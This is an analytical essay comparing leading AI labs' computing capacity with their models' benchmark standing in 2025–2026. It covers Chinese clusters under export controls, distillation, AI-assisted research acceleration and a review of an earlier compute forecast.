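Both methods miss Safe Superintelligence, which still has no released model and no site under its name in the June table. Outsiders may have no way to tell that a lab is renting part of a cloud company's site.

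### Timing and blind spots

Capacity can reveal a new competitor months before its models do. Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100e in September 2024, when xAI had no model near the top. Grok 3 came out five months later and scored within 4 points of the best model at the time.

Meta in 2026 is a clearer example. In March its best model on the index was still Llama 4 Maverick, released the previous April. It was 25 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, or almost two years of progress at the index's recent pace. A count based on models would have excluded Meta, although Prometheus already had about 419,000 H100e. On April 8 Meta released Muse Spark and came within 6 points of the top. Fifteen days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which put Meta more than 9 points behind and outside the 7-point cutoff again, even though Meta's computing capacity had not shrunk during this period.

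A model-based count can also lag behind a loss of hardware. SpaceXAI has rented out much of Colossus 2 and may have kept less than a quarter of the site, but Grok 4.6, from August, still has the same score. Even if the company could no longer train a competitive successor, it would stay on the list until other developers moved far enough ahead, which could take half a year with a 7-point cutoff.

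Capacity-based counts have the opposite weakness, because they can credit a company with computing that isn't running yet. The count here relies on estimated opening dates at Prometheus and New Carlisle. Without them, Meta and Amazon would both fall below half of Colossus 2's size, and the number of owners would drop from five to three. A released model proves that its developer had either enough computing to make it or access to someone else's model.

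If a lab has already released a strong model, a better one kept for internal use may change its rank but not the number of developers. Unreleased models distort a release-based count only when a lab has released nothing, or nothing close to its best work. Meta was in that position in early 2026, and a capacity-based count would have included it throughout.

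## Testing whether computing capacity predicts who reaches the frontier

In late 2024 Meta had a cluster of 100,000 H100s, yet in March 2026 its best model was still 25 points behind the leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By September 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot had a model within six points of the top, and outsiders have found no large cluster that it uses. So capacity doesn't fully explain who reaches the frontier. How much it does explain depends on whether a developer needs a lot of capacity, whether a lot is enough, and whether more of it leads to a better model.

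### Five labs, by computing and by model

The table compares Epoch AI's estimate of each leading lab's computing capacity in December 2025 with the lab's best ECI score from the autumn of 2026. The top three scores come from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and the other two are from September 1.

| Lab | H100e, December 2025 | Best model | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | GPT-6 Astra | 169 |
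| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Gemini 4 Argon | 166 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 |
| Meta | 996,000 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Grok 4.6 | 156 |

Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved further ahead. Their newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, top the index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Epoch AI scored Fable 5.2 at 174.

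The labs with more computing mostly have the better models. The rank correlation between computing and model scores is about 0.72, where 1 means the two orders match exactly and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If computing had nothing to do with the scores, the two orders would still match at least this well about one time in twelve.

Small choices in the analysis change that result a lot. If we use the labs' places in Artificial Analysis's September 4 ranking instead, the correlation drops to about 0.3. The computing estimates are also too uncertain to rank the labs reliably. These labs are in the comparison because they have a great deal of computing, and the largest total is less than three times the smallest, so the table is little help in judging a developer with a tenth as much.

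Ownership predicts who reaches the frontier far less well than use does. If we rank the same labs by the largest site each owns, SpaceXAI comes first, Meta second and Google third, while OpenAI and Anthropic tie for last. This is almost the reverse of the ranking by model, and the correlation between the two rankings is about −0.9.

A year of progress at the frontier can be used to estimate how large a gap in scores the gap in computing should produce. Suppose that each year training compute at the frontier grows fourfold and methods become six times as efficient. Effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) then grows 24-fold a year, and the top score rises about 14 points. On the same scale, OpenAI's 2.8-fold computing advantage over SpaceXAI would correspond to about 4.6 points.

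The actual gap between OpenAI and SpaceXAI was 5.5 points on September 1 and about 13 in October, after OpenAI had released a new model and SpaceXAI hadn't. Computing capacity might therefore account for most of the September gap but only about a third of the October gap.

### Large clusters without a leading model

SpaceXAI owns the largest site in the world, which makes it the obvious case against the idea that capacity is enough. When the company released Grok 4.6 in August, it claimed that the model was as intelligent as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 (Hall, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, 2026). iClarified's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6, Matching GPT-5.6 Sol on AI Index* (2026) gave the claim some outside support, reporting a tie with GPT-5.6 Sol on an AI index. On ECI, though, Grok 4.6 scored more than six points below Fable 5.

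Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its index in October, and by late that month Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and Gemini 4 Argon was sixth with 50, so no Grok model in the comparison scored higher than 50.

But SpaceXAI is a counterexample only if we count the computing it owns rather than the computing it uses. It ranked fifth in computing used in December 2025 and fourth by ECI score, so the two ranks were close. It has since rented out much of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1.

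People disagree about what the rentals mean. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay written before Grok 4.6 came out, attributes the loss of Colossus 1 to weakness at SpaceXAI, which it describes as losing key staff and unable to use the site. That may be too harsh, because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2 and gets a high rent. Still, a lab with more promising experiments than its chips could run would probably not have rented out so many of them.

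Meta is a stronger case, because its lab had about 84% as much computing capacity as Anthropic in December 2025. On October 12, 2026, Meta released two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta calls the first a frontier model that leads on personal and professional agents (*Muse Wonder*, 2026), and Bell reports that the company considers itself level with the leaders (*Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*, 2026).

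The outside evidence is less favorable to Meta. Muse Wonder Full had the best score on one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's new index, and that test makes up 5% of the total. Overall, it too scored no higher than 50, at least eight points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Meta is much closer to the frontier than it was in March, but it hasn't caught up by this measure.

Second Thoughts counted five companies that could afford the billions a leading model costs, and judged that Meta, xAI and Google were getting little for the money. It called Google the most surprising failure, partly because Google DeepMind engineers preferred Claude to their own company's tools. A few months later Gemini 4 Argon was within three points of the top, whereas Gemini 3.8 Flash had been 157 points behind in early September. Part of that gain comes from comparing a large model with one from Google's smaller, cheaper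 line. Google's hardware can hardly have changed enough in six weeks to explain the rest, so a lab's rank on any one date also depends on where it is in its release cycle.

### Whether capacity pays off after a delay

One possible defense of SpaceXAI and Meta is that companies need time to train and release a model after installing the chips. xAI released Grok 3 five months after Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100e. Meta trained Muse Wonder on the first phase of Prometheus, which had about 419,000 H100e by March 2026, and released it seven months later.

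At that pace, the chips SpaceXAI had running at Colossus 2 in June 2026 should contribute to a model by early 2027. Morales reported in September that the company planned to add 660,000 more chips by the end of the year, and those would contribute in mid-2027. If SpaceXAI took chips back from its tenants in May 2027, they would contribute at about the end of that year.

The reply needs deadlines like these because, without them, any disappointing lab can be described as one that hasn't succeeded yet. Meta has already missed one of these deadlines. It still had no leading model more than a year after its 2024 cluster was ready.

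Between that failure and Muse Wonder, Meta set up a new lab and hired heavily. Prometheus was also about four times as large as the earlier cluster. Either change could explain the better result, and one company's history isn't enough to tell which did. It does show that a frontier-sized cluster can produce very little for more than a year.

### Developers with a tenth of the computing

To test whether large capacity is necessary, we have to look at developers that lack it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how they might compete. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined.

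A small lab can close such a gap only with methods that help it more than they help its larger rivals, because a tenfold gap doesn't shrink if every lab gets three times as much out of each chip.

Labs with less computing probably don't have an advantage in inventing better algorithms. Testing an idea takes computing, and the large labs can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. A shortage of chips pushes researchers to economize, and DeepSeek has produced some notable ideas, but modern language models, the study of how they improve with scale, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

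Copying existing models is more promising. A small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several imitations of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, appeared within months. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, while a speculative estimate for o1 is ten times that.

But large labs can also copy small ones, especially when the small ones publish their models. A copier also needs time to work out which ideas matter, and then perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader keeps working. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them the cost of research.

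Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one, is the method that most favors small labs. It needs little data, since around 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from conversations with Claude. R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Models trained on its output scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters but only 28.9% with 1.5 billion.

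Distillation has other limits. Distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their developers targeted but worse on other tasks. Reasoning across many kinds of task still seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning. Leading developers can also withhold their best models, which leaves less for others to distill.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make up for a several-fold gap in computing but probably not a tenfold one. A breakthrough in algorithms could change that.

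A developer that reaches the frontier later also needs less computing to get there. Suppose a small developer always has a tenth of the leader's computing, both grow fourfold a year, and methods become six times as efficient each year. Effective computing then grows 24-fold a year, so the small developer reaches any level of capability about nine months (0.72 years) after the leader, because 24 to the power 0.72 is about 10. If distillation cuts the computing needed by another factor of three, the delay falls to about four and a half months. These estimates are crude, but a tenfold shortage of chips seems to delay a developer by months rather than exclude it.

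### China's clusters and models

Chinese developers are the best real-world test of that estimate, because US export controls limit the chips they can buy regardless of how good their models are.

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest Chinese sites anyone has measured. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its power from the cooling equipment in satellite images and its chips from Huawei's sales. They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs were in operation, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

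That was about 7% of Colossus 2 in early November. By the end of the month Colossus 2 had grown, and Horinger's share had fallen to about 5.5%.

Horinger is limited by its chips rather than its power. Its four AI buildings, one of which is not yet running, have 286 MW of IT power, which would support about 350,000 H100e at the density of Stargate Abilene. But Huawei's 910C does only about 0.76 times the work of an H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 do about 2.5 times. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that the total computing power of the chips Huawei produces is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

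China's total is still substantial. Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, equal to roughly 690,000 H100e. That exceeds the upper requirement of 480,000, but the chips are spread over many sites and owners. Horinger used only about 11% of them. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites, at Ulanqab and Wuhu, likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, though Epoch AI's latest estimate for Wuhu is lower.

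Large training runs are possible even with a small total in H100e. At 40% utilization, Horinger could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. Alibaba's Zhangbei site may also be more useful for reinforcement learning than its total of about 32,000 H100e suggests.

Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, and a lab that rents a large cluster in another country isn't really short of computing. The site in Johor, Malaysia, whose owner and users are unknown, had more than three times Horinger's computing in June. No public record connects the site to a Chinese developer. If one does use most of its computing, the case that a lab can reach the frontier without a large cluster becomes much weaker.

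On September 1, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 5.2 points below the top score on ECI, which put it four to five months behind at the index's recent pace. It was nearly 12 points, or about ten months, behind October's top score. Mantell and Stewart report a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks for the best model with downloadable weights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. These figures are close to the range of four and a half to nine months in the rough calculation above, though the agreement could easily be luck.

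The gap looks wider on other tests. On the new Artificial Analysis index, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, which was 12 points behind the leader. On the previous version of the index, the best model of this kind was three points behind. The new version relies much more on private questions, which developers can't prepare for. That fits the view in Second Thoughts that Chinese models do better on benchmarks than in real use and lag by about eight months. But the new version also tests different skills, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than any other model on one of its coding tests.

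No Chinese developer has taken the overall lead, and several may have come close partly by learning from American models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's output. A developer therefore doesn't seem to need large capacity to follow the frontier closely, provided another developer has the capacity to lead. There is no recent example of a developer leading without large capacity.

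### Research computing and the pace of progress

A developer that wants to lead has to find new methods. Its total computing for research matters more for this than the size of its largest cluster, because experiments can run on many separate groups of chips.

Some ideas also look worthless until researchers test them at scale. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, a change to a model's design that reduces the memory it needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major problem and the benefit was hard to see. It became crucial as models grew. A lab that had only enough computing capacity for small experiments might have dropped the idea.

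In the closest look at research inside a leading lab, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal scores, training compute and staffing, and interviewing roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

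Both numbers are uncertain. The speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main steps.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause of the acceleration. That counts against one explanation in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Anthropic had made an unusually large jump in the size of its training runs. METR's conclusion doesn't settle whether computing for experiments grew, but Tadepalli argues that it must have. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

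Suppose AI makes Anthropic's researchers twice as productive. With the same chips, progress would speed up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. The researchers would have twice as many ideas but only enough computing to test half of them, so the lab would have good reason to double its research computing too, which would raise the total speedup to a factor of 2.

In that case, 55% of the speedup comes from labor and 45% from computing. Applying these shares to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to computing, and other causes make up the rest.

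Greenblatt's view of AI's effect on labor offers a loose check. To double the pace of research with no extra computing, Anthropic's researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI's effect was equivalent to making everyone there work four times as fast. A smaller productivity gain combined with more chips is easier to believe.

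The weak assumption is that each extra unit of computing costs the same as the last. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli thinks this is probably false. A lab gets more research computing by buying chips in a tight market or by taking them from training and customers. If the cost rises steeply, the lab adds less computing and AI deserves more of the credit. By Tadepalli's numbers, though, AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of extra computing rises about 2.5 times with every doubling.

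The price of renting chips has risen. Google pays SpaceX about $4.60 per H100e-hour, compared with the $1.95 that Epoch AI assumed for Anthropic in 2024, an increase of about 2.4 times. Over 2025 alone, Anthropic's computing appears to have grown nearly sixfold. If the price had risen 2.5 times with each doubling, that growth would have raised it about tenfold. The comparison is rough, because the supply of chips was also growing and the price of rented chips doesn't include what a lab gives up when it turns customers away.

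Tadepalli's argument seems right in direction, but the 44% is much less certain than it looks because it depends on guessed exponents and METR's equally tentative 80%. Research computing probably contributed substantially, which is what matters for a capacity-based count.

The same formula may also explain why computing capacity is such a poor guide to which of the leading labs is ahead. In December 2025, SpaceXAI had about 35% of OpenAI's computing capacity, and Anthropic had 68%. If their researchers had been as productive as OpenAI's and they had used the same share of their chips for research, SpaceXAI would have progressed about 63% as fast as OpenAI, and Anthropic about 84% as fast. Somewhat better researchers or better AI assistance could cancel out Anthropic's disadvantage.

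That assistance is becoming an advantage for the leaders, who can use their best models before anyone else. In the spring of 2026, only Anthropic's own engineers could use Mythos for ordinary work.

### Good models also pay for clusters

Computing capacity and model capability could be correlated even if capacity had no effect on capability. A developer with a good model attracts customers and investors, and can use their money to rent more chips.

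Anthropic's history fits that pattern. It spent 37% as much as OpenAI on computing in 2024 and 42% as much in 2025. Yet by early 2026, according to Second Thoughts, nearly all insiders agreed that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered most. Its really large spending came later, reaching an annual rate of close to $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026, as You found. A comparison made in late 2026 would show that both labs had excellent models and a lot of computing, but it would miss that much of Anthropic's computing came after its models were already excellent.

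A lab's success can also affect how many chips it uses. SpaceXAI would have had fewer chips to spare if more people had wanted to use Grok. Counting chips by who uses them therefore partly measures how well a lab's earlier models sold, which makes the count look better at predicting success than it is.

One way around this problem is to look at labs whose computing doesn't depend on selling their models. Google and Meta can pay for chips with advertising revenue, and SpaceXAI is backed by a rocket and satellite business. All three trail OpenAI and Anthropic, which have to persuade customers and investors that their models are worth the money. With only five labs, this is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if good models lead to computing capacity more reliably than the reverse.

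The export controls, by contrast, provide the best evidence that capacity has an effect of its own. They restrict Chinese labs' computing for reasons unrelated to the quality of any one lab's models, and those labs have stayed months behind. But Chinese labs also have less access to capital than American labs and lose many researchers to them, so a lack of chips can't explain the whole gap.

### How Nesov's forecast turned out

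In June 2025 Nesov expected a frontier training system in 2026 to have about a million H100e. For each of the five companies he named, the table compares his forecast with the largest single site, or share of a site, that the company was using at the end of November 2026.

| Lab | Forecast for 2026 | H100e at one site | Reached a million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 1,019,000 | Yes |
| Google | Yes | 637,000 | Only with linked sites |
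| Anthropic | Plausible | 818,000 | Not quite |
| Meta | Plausible | 770,000 | Not quite |
| SpaceXAI | Plausible | About 325,000 | Only as an owner |

Counting only OpenAI as having reached a million is too strict, because Google can train across several sites. Anthropic and Meta may also have reached a million, within Epoch AI's usual margin of error. SpaceXAI built more than Nesov required, then rented most of it to other companies. Nesov also correctly predicted the size of the leading systems 18 months ahead, even though the record doubles every seven months.

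His list of names has also held up, since no sixth company has built or rented a system of that size for its own frontier models. But the list was a fairly easy prediction, because the five labs were already the leaders when he wrote, and a forecast of no change would have named the same five.

He gave a Chinese company only a tiny chance, and Horinger has about 8% of the computing capacity he had in mind. But in September, Moonshot's model was slightly ahead of Google's on ECI, even though Moonshot had no known cluster close to that capacity. He predicted who would have the hardware much better than he predicted who would have a model near the top.

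The hardware also far exceeded what many frontier runs needed. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and a system as fast as a million H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days at 40% utilization.
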